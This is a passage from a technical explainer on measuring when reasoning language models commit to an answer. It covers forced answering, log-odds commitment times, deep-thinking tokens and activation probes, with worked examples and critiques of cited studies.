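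If a model answers after 400 tokens at low effort and 3,000 at high effort, it may have found the answer sooner at low effort, or it may just have stopped sooner. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, separate these possibilities with matched horizons. They let the low-effort run finish, cut the high-effort run to the same length (400 tokens in this example), and make the model answer from each piece of reasoning under identical instructions.

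On 198 GPQA questions and 500 from MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b answered more accurately from completed low- and medium-effort reasoning than from unfinished high-effort reasoning of the same length. The difference was 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points. Finished reasoning usually contains a conclusion, so this difference may not mean that the models solve problems faster at lower effort.

So Carlon and colleagues also compared all runs at a fixed 512 tokens and sorted the pairs by which run had finished. Suppose that in 50 of 100 pairs only the lower-effort run has finished, and that it is right on 15 more of those questions than the high-effort run. Those pairs then contribute 15 points to the overall gap. The measured contributions were:

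| State of the two runs at 512 tokens | Contribution to lower effort's advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Lower effort finished, high effort still reasoning | +3.4 to +15.8 |
| Both still reasoning | −1.0 to +3.2 |
| Both finished | −1.5 to +0.1 |

Most of the advantage came from stopping and answering sooner. While both runs were still reasoning, no difference in accuracy was clearly distinguishable from zero. High effort could still be more accurate if allowed to finish.

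Finishing early also made wrong answers more extreme. In 20.9% to 36.0% of the completed lower-effort runs, the model gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000, compared with 0.2% to 11.7% of the interrupted high-effort runs.

An instruction can have a different effect from an effort setting. When Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to be concise and prioritize giving a usable answer early, its median reasoning on MMLU-Pro fell from 1,083 tokens to 679, and accuracy at 512 tokens rose by 3.8 points. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points even among pairs in which neither run had finished, so the instruction had changed the reasoning itself as well as its length. Stating a token limit had much less effect. Increasing the stated limit from 512 to 16,384 raised median reasoning on GPQA only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925.

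Carlon and colleagues are explicit that their method measures which answer is available at a given point, and not when the model decided.

### Deep-thinking tokens

Chen and colleagues, whose plot of settling layers appeared in the first section, propose weighting tokens by how late in the layers the model settles on them. The distance between the logit-lens probabilities at layer l, p(l), and those at the last layer, p(L), is

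D(l) = H(½p(l) + ½p(L)) − ½H(p(l)) − ½H(p(L))

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The distance D, in bits, runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no tokens in common. If a middle layer is certain of token B and the last layer is certain of token D, each prediction has an entropy of 0, their average is an even split with an entropy of 1 bit, and the distance is 1 bit.

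The token's settling layer, c, is the first at which the smallest distance so far is no greater than a threshold g:

c = the smallest l for which min(D(1), …, D(l)) ≤ g

A deep-thinking token is one that settles in the last part of the stack, at or after layer ρL, rounded up. Chen and colleagues set g to 0.5 and ρ to 0.85. For a text of T tokens,

deep-thinking ratio = (number of tokens with c ≥ ρL, rounded up) / T

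In a model with 10 layers, ρL is 8.5, so only layers 9 and 10 count as deep. Suppose the model writes four tokens, and every distance before layer 6 is above 0.5:

| Token | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Settling layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 6 |
| journey | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 7 |
| takes | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 7 |
| 95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 9 |

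Only "95" is a deep-thinking token, so the ratio is 1/4. The formula places "takes" at layer 7, although its prediction moves away again at layer 8. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, describes settling as the point after which the reading stops changing. With the same threshold, that definition would place "takes" at layer 9 and double the ratio to 1/2.

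Chen and colleagues compared the ratio with response length in eight combinations of model and effort setting on four sets of mathematics and science questions. The ratio's correlation with accuracy averaged 0.687 and was negative in only 2 of the 32 cases. Length's correlation with accuracy averaged −0.594 and was positive in only three cases, all from gpt-oss-120b at low effort, where more reasoning may still have been useful.

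These correlations look stronger than they are. Chen and colleagues sorted the responses into five groups and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between individual responses. The groups also mix responses to different questions, so an easy question could produce short, correct answers with a high ratio even if the ratio doesn't measure effort. The correlation also depends on how distance is measured. For gpt-oss-120b at medium effort on one mathematics competition, it was 0.869 with the distance above, but −0.698 with another common measure of the difference between probabilities.

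The ratio also falls when the effort setting rises, even though accuracy improves. Chen and colleagues suggest that higher effort spreads the computation over more tokens, so that each needs less revision in the late layers, and they caution against comparing ratios between models or settings. Because the ratio is a share of tokens, it can also be low in a response with a lot of late revision. On one geometry problem, gpt-oss-120b wrote a correct response of 3,725 tokens with a ratio of 19.0% (about 710 deep-thinking tokens) and a wrong one of 27,724 tokens with a ratio of 13.9% (about 3,850).

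## How is a commitment time calculated from the model's own probabilities?

A token count covers the whole chain of thought, so researchers need to measure the model's preference at each token to find the commitment time. Zhang and colleagues calculate this preference from the probabilities the model gives to a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no, without training a classifier. In short arithmetic tasks, the preference settled an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the model stated its verdict. In a stricter version, the average was only 4 to 14 tokens, and that lead probably came partly from the model having already written a line that revealed the verdict.

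### From probabilities to log-odds

At any point in the text, a wording's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model would write it next. If the wording takes several tokens, their log-probabilities add up:

S(wording) = log p(first token) + log p(second token, given the first) + …

An answer can have more than one wording, so the method adds up the probabilities of all of them:

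S(answer) = log(e^S(wording 1) + e^S(wording 2) + …)

Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.18, "Yes" 0.12 and "no" 0.25. Each form of yes is less probable than "no", but together they total 0.30. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this problem using "computer" and "PC", which split the probability of what may be a single answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* added up the probabilities of such variants and found that the correct answer had substantial probability in 16% to 47% of the cases where instruction-trained Qwen and Llama models answered falsely.

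Every additional token lowers the score, which puts longer wordings at a disadvantage, as *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) points out. Dividing the score by length would reduce this effect, but the result would no longer be the wording's log-probability.

For a yes-or-no question, the preference is the difference between the two scores, called the log-odds:

δ = S(yes) − S(no)

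A positive δ favours yes and a negative one favours no. If these were the only possible answers, the probability of yes would be

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−δ)

With scores of −1.2 for yes and −3.6 for no, δ is 2.4 and the probability of yes is about 0.92.

The model's actual probabilities in this example are 0.30 for yes and 0.03 for no. The calculation ignores the other 0.67, which is the probability of any other text. δ therefore measures which of the two answers is more likely, not how likely the model is to give either one next. Halfway through a sum, for example, the model will almost certainly write another number next, so the scores for yes and no might be −21.2 and −23.6, but δ would still be 2.4.

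In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues scored phrases that fit the final line of the response. If the phrases are "Verdict: yes" and "Verdict: no", the shared word "Verdict:" adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out. δ is then the log-odds of "yes" over "no" immediately after "Verdict:", as if a researcher had inserted that word partway through the working. In this case the method amounts to forced answering, except that it uses the model's probabilities instead of a generated answer.

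### Onset, commitment and lead

Answer onset is the first token at which a parser can extract the verdict. For a chosen threshold γ, the other two quantities are:

commitment time = the earliest token t before onset at which |δ| ≥ γ, and from which δ favours the eventual answer at every token until onset

lead = answer onset − commitment time

Here is an invented run in which the model answers yes at token 7:

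| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | −0.5 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Probability of yes | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 2.5 moves commitment from token 3 to token 5 and shortens the lead from 4 tokens to 2.

At token 4, δ drops to 1.6, which is below both thresholds. The commitment time is still token 3, because the definition only requires "yes" to stay ahead once the margin has reached the threshold. If δ had dropped to −0.1 instead, "no" would have been briefly ahead and the commitment time would have moved to token 5. If the margin never reaches the threshold before onset, the run has no commitment time.

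Zhang and colleagues tested only questions with two answers. For a question with four options, a researcher would also have to choose what the threshold applies to, such as the leading option's margin over the runner-up or how concentrated the probabilities are overall.

The calculated commitment time also depends on how often the preferred move is checked. Okcu and colleagues typically checked it every 20 tokens because their reasoning traces were much longer. A preference that changes and changes back between two checks appears constant, so the calculated commitment time can be too early.

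### Why rerunning the model proves nothing

At temperature 0, stopping the model partway and letting it continue can't show when it committed to an answer. The model always takes the most probable next token, which depends only on the text so far. If it restarts after token 1, it produces the same token 2, then the same token 3, and so on to the same verdict. The run in the table would end in "yes" even if it restarted at token 1, where "no" was more probable. Zhang and colleagues therefore reject a constant answer across such reruns as evidence of early commitment.

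The rounding differences described in the first section can still change the output at temperature 0. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, a response from Qwen3-8B changed from token 58 onwards when the prompt ran in a batch of eight. Such a change does not necessarily show indecision.

Continuing a response from a midpoint is informative if the model samples its tokens. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) generated many random continuations from each point in a response and recorded the share that ended in each answer. With hundreds of continuations per point, these shares mostly stayed flat or drifted slowly, but changed sharply at a few "forking points". The method takes a lot of computation. Running it on 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models took 1.77 billion tokens.

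Using fewer samples adds noise, which is a particular problem for commitment times because a single false reversal of the leading answer late in the run would delay the measured time until after it. Suppose 60% of continuations from every point would end in yes and the rest in no. With 20 samples, no would come out ahead by chance at about one point in eight. With 200 samples, this would happen at fewer than one point in 500. Bigelow and colleagues found that the error shrank roughly with the square root of the number of samples, and that pooling neighbouring points between forks could replace some of the extra sampling.

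Random continuations also measure something different from δ, because the model can keep reasoning before it answers. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) stopped Qwen3-32B a tenth of the way through working out 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. All eight continuations reached the correct answer, −50, but the model gave 50 when it had to answer immediately. A model that can reliably do this sum would reach −50 from almost any starting point, including the bare question. The matching continuations therefore show that the outcome was predictable, but not that the model had already worked it out. Wang and Zhu, however, take cases like this to mean that the model already has the answer but can't yet express it.

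### Leads of 17 to 31 tokens

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 at temperature 0. According to LM Studio's *qwen3 4b 2507* (2025), this version does not produce a separate block of reasoning, so it showed its working only in a template that the prompt told it to fill in. The basic task was to say whether the sum of four numbers was even. The model added the numbers in pairs on the first two lines, gave the total on the third, wrote "even" or "odd" on the fourth and answered yes or no on the fifth. Two variants changed the labels on the lines or replaced yes and no with "affirmative" and "negative". The fourth condition was the comparison of two sums described in the first section.

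These are the averages with a threshold of 2, along with the leads from the stricter replication:

| Task | Runs | Onset (token) | Changes of preferred answer | Lead (tokens) | Lead in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even total | 96 | 43.1 | 4.3 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Even total, different line labels | 96 | 53.8 | 6.6 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Even total, "affirmative" or "negative" | 96 | 41.3 | 2.4 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
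| Larger sum | 64 | 36.6 | 1.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

All but two of the 352 runs had a commitment time. Raising the threshold to 8, which requires a probability above 99.9%, still left average leads of 13.7 to 20.8 tokens. The typical lead was shorter than the average, with a median of only 9 or 10 tokens in the three even-total conditions. Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B also had positive average leads.

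A very short lead would have meant little, because any run with a large enough final margin has a lead of at least one token unless the wordings are badly chosen. Just before onset, the model is about to write the verdict word, and at temperature 0 it writes the more probable one, so δ must already favour the eventual answer.

In the comparison task, commitment came at about token 5, probably before the model had finished writing the first sum. The model may have been able to judge the comparison from the question alone, because a rough estimate is often enough to tell which of two sums is larger, but not whether a total is even. A constant bias towards one answer could also produce long leads if that was usually the model's final answer.

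In the eight comparison runs where the model committed to a wrong answer, it did so an average of 18.6 tokens before the verdict, compared with 32.9 tokens in the 54 correct runs. The preferred answer changed an average of 5.5 times in the wrong runs and 0.7 times in the correct ones. Eight runs are too few to show that commitment generally comes later for wrong answers.

### When the working gives the verdict away

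The replication used templates designed for the parser, and Zhang and colleagues checked that the parser could read the outputs before scoring any answers. The leads were much shorter, so they warned against treating any particular number of tokens as a general property of the model. In the basic task, the lead shrank because commitment came about 14 tokens later, while average onset barely changed, from token 43.1 to 42.7.

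The template may explain much of the remaining lead. By the end of the fourth line, the model has written "even" or "odd", so a reader already knows whether the verdict will be yes or no, but the parser looks for the verdict only on the fifth line. The line break and the label "Verdict:" take up roughly three or four tokens. If the replication kept the same order of lines, a lead of 3.5 tokens means the model committed at about the time it wrote "even" or "odd". If the parser had accepted the fourth line as an answer, the measured lead would have been almost zero.

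The longer leads in the main experiment can't all come from the fourth line. But the median lead in the basic task, 10 tokens, reaches back roughly to the end of the third line, where the model has written the total and a reader can see whether it is even.

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) encountered the same problem in fact-checking. The model had to write its reasoning before choosing one of four verdicts, and Xu examined whether the verdict's probability showed any hesitation. Across 279 responses, the probability of the chosen verdict never fell below 0.99998. Xu concluded that the model had already committed to a verdict in its reasoning and then simply repeated it.

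Onset also depends on what the parser accepts. Some of the other models wrote "line5: Final answer = yes", but the strict parser accepted only the line without its number, so it found no answer until Zhang and colleagues relaxed the rule. Freer text is harder to parse. Okcu and colleagues looked for the first concluding sentence that named the eventual move and had no later sentence naming a different one, and they found such a sentence in only 753 of 1,276 decisions.

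### Dependence on the wording

Zhang and colleagues rescored their replication using only the answer words instead of the whole final line. The δ values from the two methods were almost perfectly correlated. Both methods gave the same preferred answer at every point tested in the basic task, but at only 88.8% of points when the line labels were different. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe δ as a preference between particular wordings, not as a belief that exists independently of them.

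A model's general bias towards one word can shift the measured commitment time. In the invented run, suppose 1 point of every δ came from a tendency to say yes to any question. Without that bias, the δ values would be −1.5, 0.1, 1.4, 0.6, 1.8 and 2.1. At a threshold of 2, commitment would move from token 3 to token 6, and the lead would shrink from 4 tokens to 1.

Such leanings are common. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations and found some bias in the form of the response in every one. Some models favoured a word or a position in the list of options, while others favoured the affirmative verdict, whatever its label. *RBCorr* (2026) estimates a model's bias from its average log-probabilities on questions with equal numbers of each correct answer, and corrects for it. This approach could also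 be applied to δ, although a correction estimated at the end of a question may not hold halfway through the working.

### Detecting commitment as it happens

Because commitment time can be identified only in hindsight, Zhang and colleagues also tried a simple rule that uses only past values. It stops when δ is at least 2 in either direction and the last three values favour the same answer. In the even-total conditions, the rule usually stopped within the first few tokens, and the answer favoured at that point matched the eventual answer only 51% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. In the comparison task, where the preference changed less often, the two matched 95% of the time.

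Rules tuned on other runs of the same task did much better in the replication, matching the eventual answer in 89.5% to 100% of new runs. But each condition had only 19 to 29 test runs, and the rules could stop only after a set share of the response, such as 65%. Calculating that share requires knowing the response's length in advance, which is easy with a fixed template but not with open-ended reasoning.

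### Trying to move the preference

Zhang and colleagues also trained a linear formula to estimate δ from the model's activations. On new runs of the same task, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.93 to 0.96. The correlation fell to 0.44 when they tested the formula on the condition with different line labels after training it only on the other conditions.

To test whether the activations influence the preference, they used activation steering, adding a vector associated with one answer to the activation at layer 24 and recalculating δ. At the highest steering strength, δ moved in the intended direction in 68% of cases, by 0.115 on average. The average margin before steering was 2.58, more than twenty times as large, so the preferred answer changed in only 1.6% of cases. In a small test where the model went on to write its verdict, no final answers changed.

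The steering was too weak for the unchanged answers to show that the steered activations are irrelevant to the verdict. The unchanged answers also don't show that the model's answer had become fixed, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare steering before and after the commitment time.

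## When does the answer stabilise if the reasoning is cut short?

Zhang and colleagues could score every token because their model filled in a template of about 40 tokens. Reasoning models often write thousands, so researchers usually stop them after each sentence or paragraph and make them answer immediately. With this method, called forced answering, the answer tends to stop changing well before the reasoning ends, often because of a single sentence. But forcing an answer can produce one the model had not settled on, so a stable forced answer is weaker evidence of a decision than it appears.

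### How forced answering works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Let the model finish its reasoning once, then split the text into sentences, paragraphs or blocks of tokens.
2. Keep the question and only the first part of the reasoning.
3. Add the marker that closes the thinking block, so that the model moves on to its answer.
4. Add an answer cue, such as "Therefore, the final answer is", which leaves the model only the answer to fill in.
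5. Record the answer and its probability, then repeat with a longer part of the reasoning.

A run of 50 sentences needs 51 readings, because researchers also take one with no reasoning at all.

The cue is necessary because closing the thinking block doesn't always stop the reasoning. When *OS-Pruner* (2026) left out the cue, some models interrupted very early continued reasoning in the answer section, although gpt-oss-20b gave only an answer.

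The method comes from research on whether a chain of thought shows how a model reached its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the reasoning was post hoc, meaning written after the model had settled on its conclusion. They collected 100 samples of reasoning from a model with 175 billion parameters for each problem in eight multiple-choice sets, and cut each sample short after each sentence in turn. If the model gave the same answer without the later sentences as it did with the full reasoning, they counted those sentences as post hoc.

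The results varied widely between tasks. On three sets of school-level science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and the forced answer rarely matched the eventual one until the last two sentences. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the forced answers differed from the eventual ones more than on any other task except AQuA, but reasoning raised accuracy by only 1 percentage point.

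The reasoning in these samples averaged four sentences, so cutting one sentence removed about a quarter of it. Later studies apply the same test to much longer reasoning.

### How often the answer changes

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b on answering multiple-choice questions, solving mathematics problems with short numerical answers, writing a search query, and choosing a software tool from a list. They made the models answer after every sentence of their reasoning and looked for the last time the answer changed.

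Answers often flickered, switching for a sentence or two and then switching back. Datta and colleagues therefore also calculated a smoothed version, which accepts a new answer only after it has appeared in several consecutive readings. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Task | Runs in which the answer changed | Tokens after the last change | Runs with a change, smoothed | Tokens after the last change, smoothed |
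|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 41.4% | 555 | 33.0% | 867 |
| Numerical answer | 80.6% | 847 | 76.5% | 1,193 |
| Search query | 46.5% | 148 | 37.0% | 107 |
| Tool choice | 2.3% | 647 | 1.2% | 856 |

In their summary, Datta and colleagues say that the answer changed in only 32% of queries and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. How often the answer changed varied widely between tasks. Qwen3-4B almost never changed its choice of tool, but it changed its answer to four out of five mathematics problems.

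The 760-token figure matches the average of the smoothed column, while the unsmoothed average is about 549. The percentages reported alongside these counts make sense only if the counts exclude runs where the answer never changed. For tool choice, that leaves about a dozen of the 1,000 runs after smoothing, yet they determine a quarter of the 760-token average.

Smoothing can also remove a real change of answer. Suppose the readings are B, B, B, B, C, C and the model finally answers C. If smoothing requires three matching readings, it returns B throughout, and the run is counted as having no change. On problems from AIME 2026, a difficult mathematics competition, smoothing raised the share of reasoning that came after the last change from 16.4% to 32.9%.

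The amount of text a model writes after its answer last changes also depends on the effort setting. On multiple-choice questions, gpt-oss-20b wrote an average of 284 tokens after that point at medium effort and 584 at high effort. These averages come from the analysis without smoothing.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the model's confidence as well as its answer. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B on two sets of competition mathematics (MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025), logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. The confidence p after each sentence is the probability of the model's top choice when it has to answer. With p₀ as the confidence before any reasoning and pₙ as the confidence after all of it, they set a threshold halfway between the two:

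threshold = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀)

A reading at or below the threshold is a "no-guess". Above it, a reading is a "mid-guess" if the answer differs from the eventual one and a "final-guess" if it matches. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises confidence the most:

boundary = the sentence i with the largest pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The same calculation works for the trace of the train question from the first section, because it has one reading per sentence. Confidence starts at 0.40 and ends at 0.97, so the threshold is 0.685.

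| Token position | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | D | B | C | B | C | C |
| Confidence | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Change in confidence | – | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 | **+0.35** | +0.12 |
| Stage | no-guess | no-guess | no-guess | no-guess | final-guess | final-guess |

The boundary is at token 80, which is also the commitment time if any preference for C counts. The two can differ, because the boundary is where confidence rises most, which may not be where the answer last changes. If the model had been 80% confident in B at token 20, the boundary would have been there, even though the answer later changed. An appendix instead defines p as the probability of the eventual answer's first token, which would avoid this problem. In practice, Scalena and colleagues found that confidence stayed above the threshold after the boundary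 in every run they analysed.

Across 3,119 runs of gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was a median of 4.6 times the second largest. In the train trace, the ratio is only 2.9. On MATH-500, most of the model's confidence readings were close to either the level before reasoning or the level after all of it.

Gemma reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the task. On MATH-500, some gpt-oss-20b runs went through one or more mid-guesses before settling on the final answer. These runs were 688 tokens long, compared with 306 for runs that went straight to the final answer.

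Scalena and colleagues tested whether the text before the boundary matters more than the text after it. They shifted a random share of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems by 1 to 5 in either direction, then forced the model to give a new answer.

| Share of numbers altered | Same answer after altering numbers up to the boundary | Same answer after altering numbers beyond it |
|---|---|---|
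| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They conclude that the later reasoning is "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer but has little or no effect on it. However, the comparison is uneven, because they deleted everything after the boundary when they altered the earlier numbers, but kept the whole text when they altered the later ones. The deletion removed any later check that might have corrected the altered numbers. The later text also had some influence, since altering half of its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs.

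### Which runs the boundary describes

Scalena and colleagues analysed only runs in which reasoning helped. They dropped a run if the model was already right without reasoning, or if reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5.

This rule excludes many ordinary cases. The answer never changed in 59% of Datta and colleagues' multiple-choice runs with Qwen3-4B, and the rule would exclude these runs whether the answer was right or wrong. Counting them as committed from the start would make the average commitment time earlier. Taken literally, the rule would also exclude the train trace, because the model's confidence in the correct answer, B, falls from 0.25 to 0.01.

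A run must contain a large rise in confidence to pass, but the rise doesn't have to be sudden. A gain of 0.5 spread evenly over 20 sentences would be 0.025 per sentence, and the largest rise would equal the second largest. The ratio of 4.6 is therefore evidence of sudden change in the runs that passed, but it doesn't show how common sudden change is overall.

A second filter removed runs in which a different answer began with the same token as the eventual one. For example, if the eventual answer is 49 and the model is about to write 420, the first token may be "4" in both cases, so its probability doesn't distinguish between them. This filter removed 51 of Gemma's 90 AIME runs, so Gemma's early boundary on that set is based on fewer than half of them.

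### Does the cue create the answer?

If the cue leaves room only for a letter, the model will give one even if it has barely started reasoning. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the cue "a soft intervention" that pushes the model to commit to an answer when it might have continued reasoning.

*VERS* (2026) directly tests how reliable a stable forced answer is. It counts an answer as settled once four consecutive readings, taken at paragraph breaks, agree. On 387 questions, this happened after a median of about 540 tokens. The experiment then compared different ways of continuing from the same text. Returning the settled answer was 39.5% accurate, 13.7 percentage points lower than letting the model finish reasoning. The model therefore changed its answer after four matching readings on at least 13.7% of the questions.

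Closing the thinking block and letting the model write its answer freely gave 49.4%, a loss of only 3.9 points. The model had done the same reasoning in both cases, so nearly 10 points of the difference came from how it had to answer. A free answer leaves room for a little more working, as *OS-Pruner* also observed, than a cue that asks only for the result.

Interrupting a calculation can also hide an answer that the model could give without any reasoning. On 100 of Dalton's addition problems, two versions of a model answered 99% and 98% correctly with no reasoning, 17% to 22% when a written solution was cut off two-thirds of the way through, and 89% to 96% after the complete solution. At the two-thirds mark, the solution may have just given the result for one column of digits, which makes the model more likely to repeat that partial result. Dalton cautions that the activations may still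 contain the information needed for the full answer. A late commitment time in a task like this may partly reflect where the reasoning was cut.

Some interrupted runs give no usable answer. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) studied whether models take "some" to mean "some but not all", and dropped 1,163 of Qwen3.5-9B's traces because at least one forced answer was invalid. The remaining traces may not be typical. In another model, EXAONE-Deep, the "not all" reading accounted for 61.5% of forced answers after 128 tokens but only 17.9% at the end, so an early majority can disappear as the reasoning continues.

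Probes avoid the cue altogether, and *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares them with forced answers.

### Sudden or gradual?

Many studies plot average confidence against the share of the reasoning completed, and these curves often rise smoothly. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), average confidence rose gradually when the model relied on its reasoning, but was high early on when it took a shortcut. A smooth average curve doesn't show whether confidence rose smoothly in any single run.

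Suppose four runs each jump from a confidence of 0.3 to 0.9, at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length:

| Share of reasoning completed | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | **0.30** |
| 30% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | **0.45** |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | **0.60** |
| 70% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | **0.75** |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.90** |

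The average confidence rises steadily, but no run has a confidence of 0.45, 0.60 or 0.75. Researchers can tell sudden from gradual commitment only by looking at individual runs, as Scalena and colleagues did by comparing the largest rise in each run with the second largest.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, also examined single runs, but without a cue. As in *Forking Fast*, they used random continuations to follow GPT-3.5's likely answers through each response. They then used a statistical model to test whether the mix of answers changed abruptly. With 30 questions per task, the share of responses with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% for tracking coin flips to 63% for joining the last letters of names, and was 27% to 43% on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of knowledge questions. Most responses without an abrupt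 change favoured one answer throughout.

Like forced answering, the logit lens can find such flat runs. In one example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), a model had to find the fastest of five runners. The score for its eventual answer was 0.97 after the first step and changed by no more than 0.03 over the next ten, while the model correctly worked out each runner's speed. Other runs change slowly, as Okcu and colleagues found with agents in a grid world. Whether commitment is sudden therefore depends on the task and on which runs a study includes.

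A sudden jump may also come when the model writes down the answer. In one of Bigelow and colleagues' examples, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model wrote the wrong actress's name, Mia Sara, in its first step of reasoning. After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Someone reading the model's reasoning could have seen the answer at the same point, as with the templates in the previous section.

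Datta and colleagues, like Scalena and colleagues, measure from the last change or the boundary to the end of the reasoning, not to answer onset. If a model writes "so x = 12" a third of the way through and spends the rest checking, both methods find a lot of text after commitment, even though the decision is already stated in the reasoning. Long stretches of later reasoning therefore don't show, on their own, that the decision was hidden.

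### Step size and threshold

Widely spaced readings can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose confidence rises by 0.1 with each of six sentences, from 0.3 to 0.9. Readings before the first sentence and after every sentence would show the gradual rise, but readings only before the first and after the last would show a single jump of 0.6.

Widely spaced readings also give a less precise estimate of when the answer stabilises. *Concise-9B* (2026) took a reading every 2,048 tokens and found that the answer was fixed before the end in 88% of traces on one set of questions and 83% on another. In half of all traces, it was fixed within the first 36% of the reasoning. But in a 6,000-token trace, a final change at token 2,100 would not appear until the reading at token 4,096, so the answer would be recorded as stabilising 68% of the way through instead of 35%.

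Percentages also depend on how much the model writes after it commits. Concise-9B, which reasons more briefly, committed at a median of 56% of the way through, mainly because it stopped sooner afterwards. If two models both commit at token 360, but one writes 1,000 tokens in total and the other 643, they commit 36% and 56% of the way through. Gemma's boundary could likewise be early because it writes more after committing, and the percentages alone can't rule this out.

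The choice of threshold matters most when the change is gradual. In each of the four runs that jump from 0.3 to 0.9, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 give the same commitment time. In the run that climbs over six sentences, a threshold of 0.5 puts commitment at the second sentence, and a threshold of 0.8 puts it at the fifth.

A fixed threshold on raw confidence can also become easier to cross as the reasoning gets longer, even if the model is no more likely to be right. In *ThinkJev*, Ding, Yang and Liu (2026) cut Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning short at set numbers of tokens on 8,359 questions with fixed options. Accuracy was 61.8% with no reasoning, 62.7% after 256 tokens, 77.4% after 1,024 and 82.7% at the end. The model's raw confidence grew faster than its accuracy. To make the probabilities match how often the model was right, Ding and colleagues had to divide the logits by 1.61 before any reasoning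 and by 4.07 after all of it. If two options' logits differ by 4, the leading option's raw probability is 98%, but its corrected probability is 92% before any reasoning and 73% after all of it.

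## Do the model's activations reveal the answer before its text does?

A probe only reads activations recorded while the model wrote, so it doesn't interrupt the reasoning as forced answering does. On questions that mostly test recall, probes predicted the eventual answer long before another model could infer it from the text. On harder science questions, the answer could be predicted from the activations and from the text at similar rates in one large model, but the rates were less similar in another.

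### Training a probe on unfinished reasoning

To train a probe, researchers let the model finish many runs, save its activations and label each run with its eventual answer. The simplest kind, a linear probe, reads the activation h at a single position. For each option k it has a list of learned weights w and a constant b:

score for option k = wₖ · h + bₖ

The scores become probabilities in the same way as logits do. Training adjusts the probe's weights until the eventual answer gets a high probability, and leaves the model unchanged. Researchers then test the probe on new questions. Every position in a run has the same label, so a probe tested on new positions from the training questions could succeed just by recognising the question.

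In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues trained probes on runs cut off at random points, so that the probes could not depend on the concluding text. They then applied the probes at every position of 528 new runs. The models, DeepSeek-R1 (a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b, answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU.

These are the results for DeepSeek-R1, averaged over all positions in each run and then over runs:

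| Probe | Accuracy at predicting the eventual answer |
|---|---|
| Linear, one position | 31.85% |
| Attention, all positions so far | 87.98% |
| Attention, trained on random labels | 28.24% |

Random guessing would give 25%, so the linear probe had learned almost nothing.

### Why pooling helps

An attention probe combines the activations from every position so far. It learns a vector q that measures how relevant each position is, and a vector v for each option that measures the evidence for it:

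weight of position j = e^(q · hⱼ) / (sum of e^(q · hᵢ) over all positions i)

score for option k = sum over all positions j of (weight of j) × (vₖ · hⱼ)

Suppose that five positions in the train trace have these values:

| Text at the position | Relevance | Weight | Evidence for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| hour | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.83 | 4 |
| minutes | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
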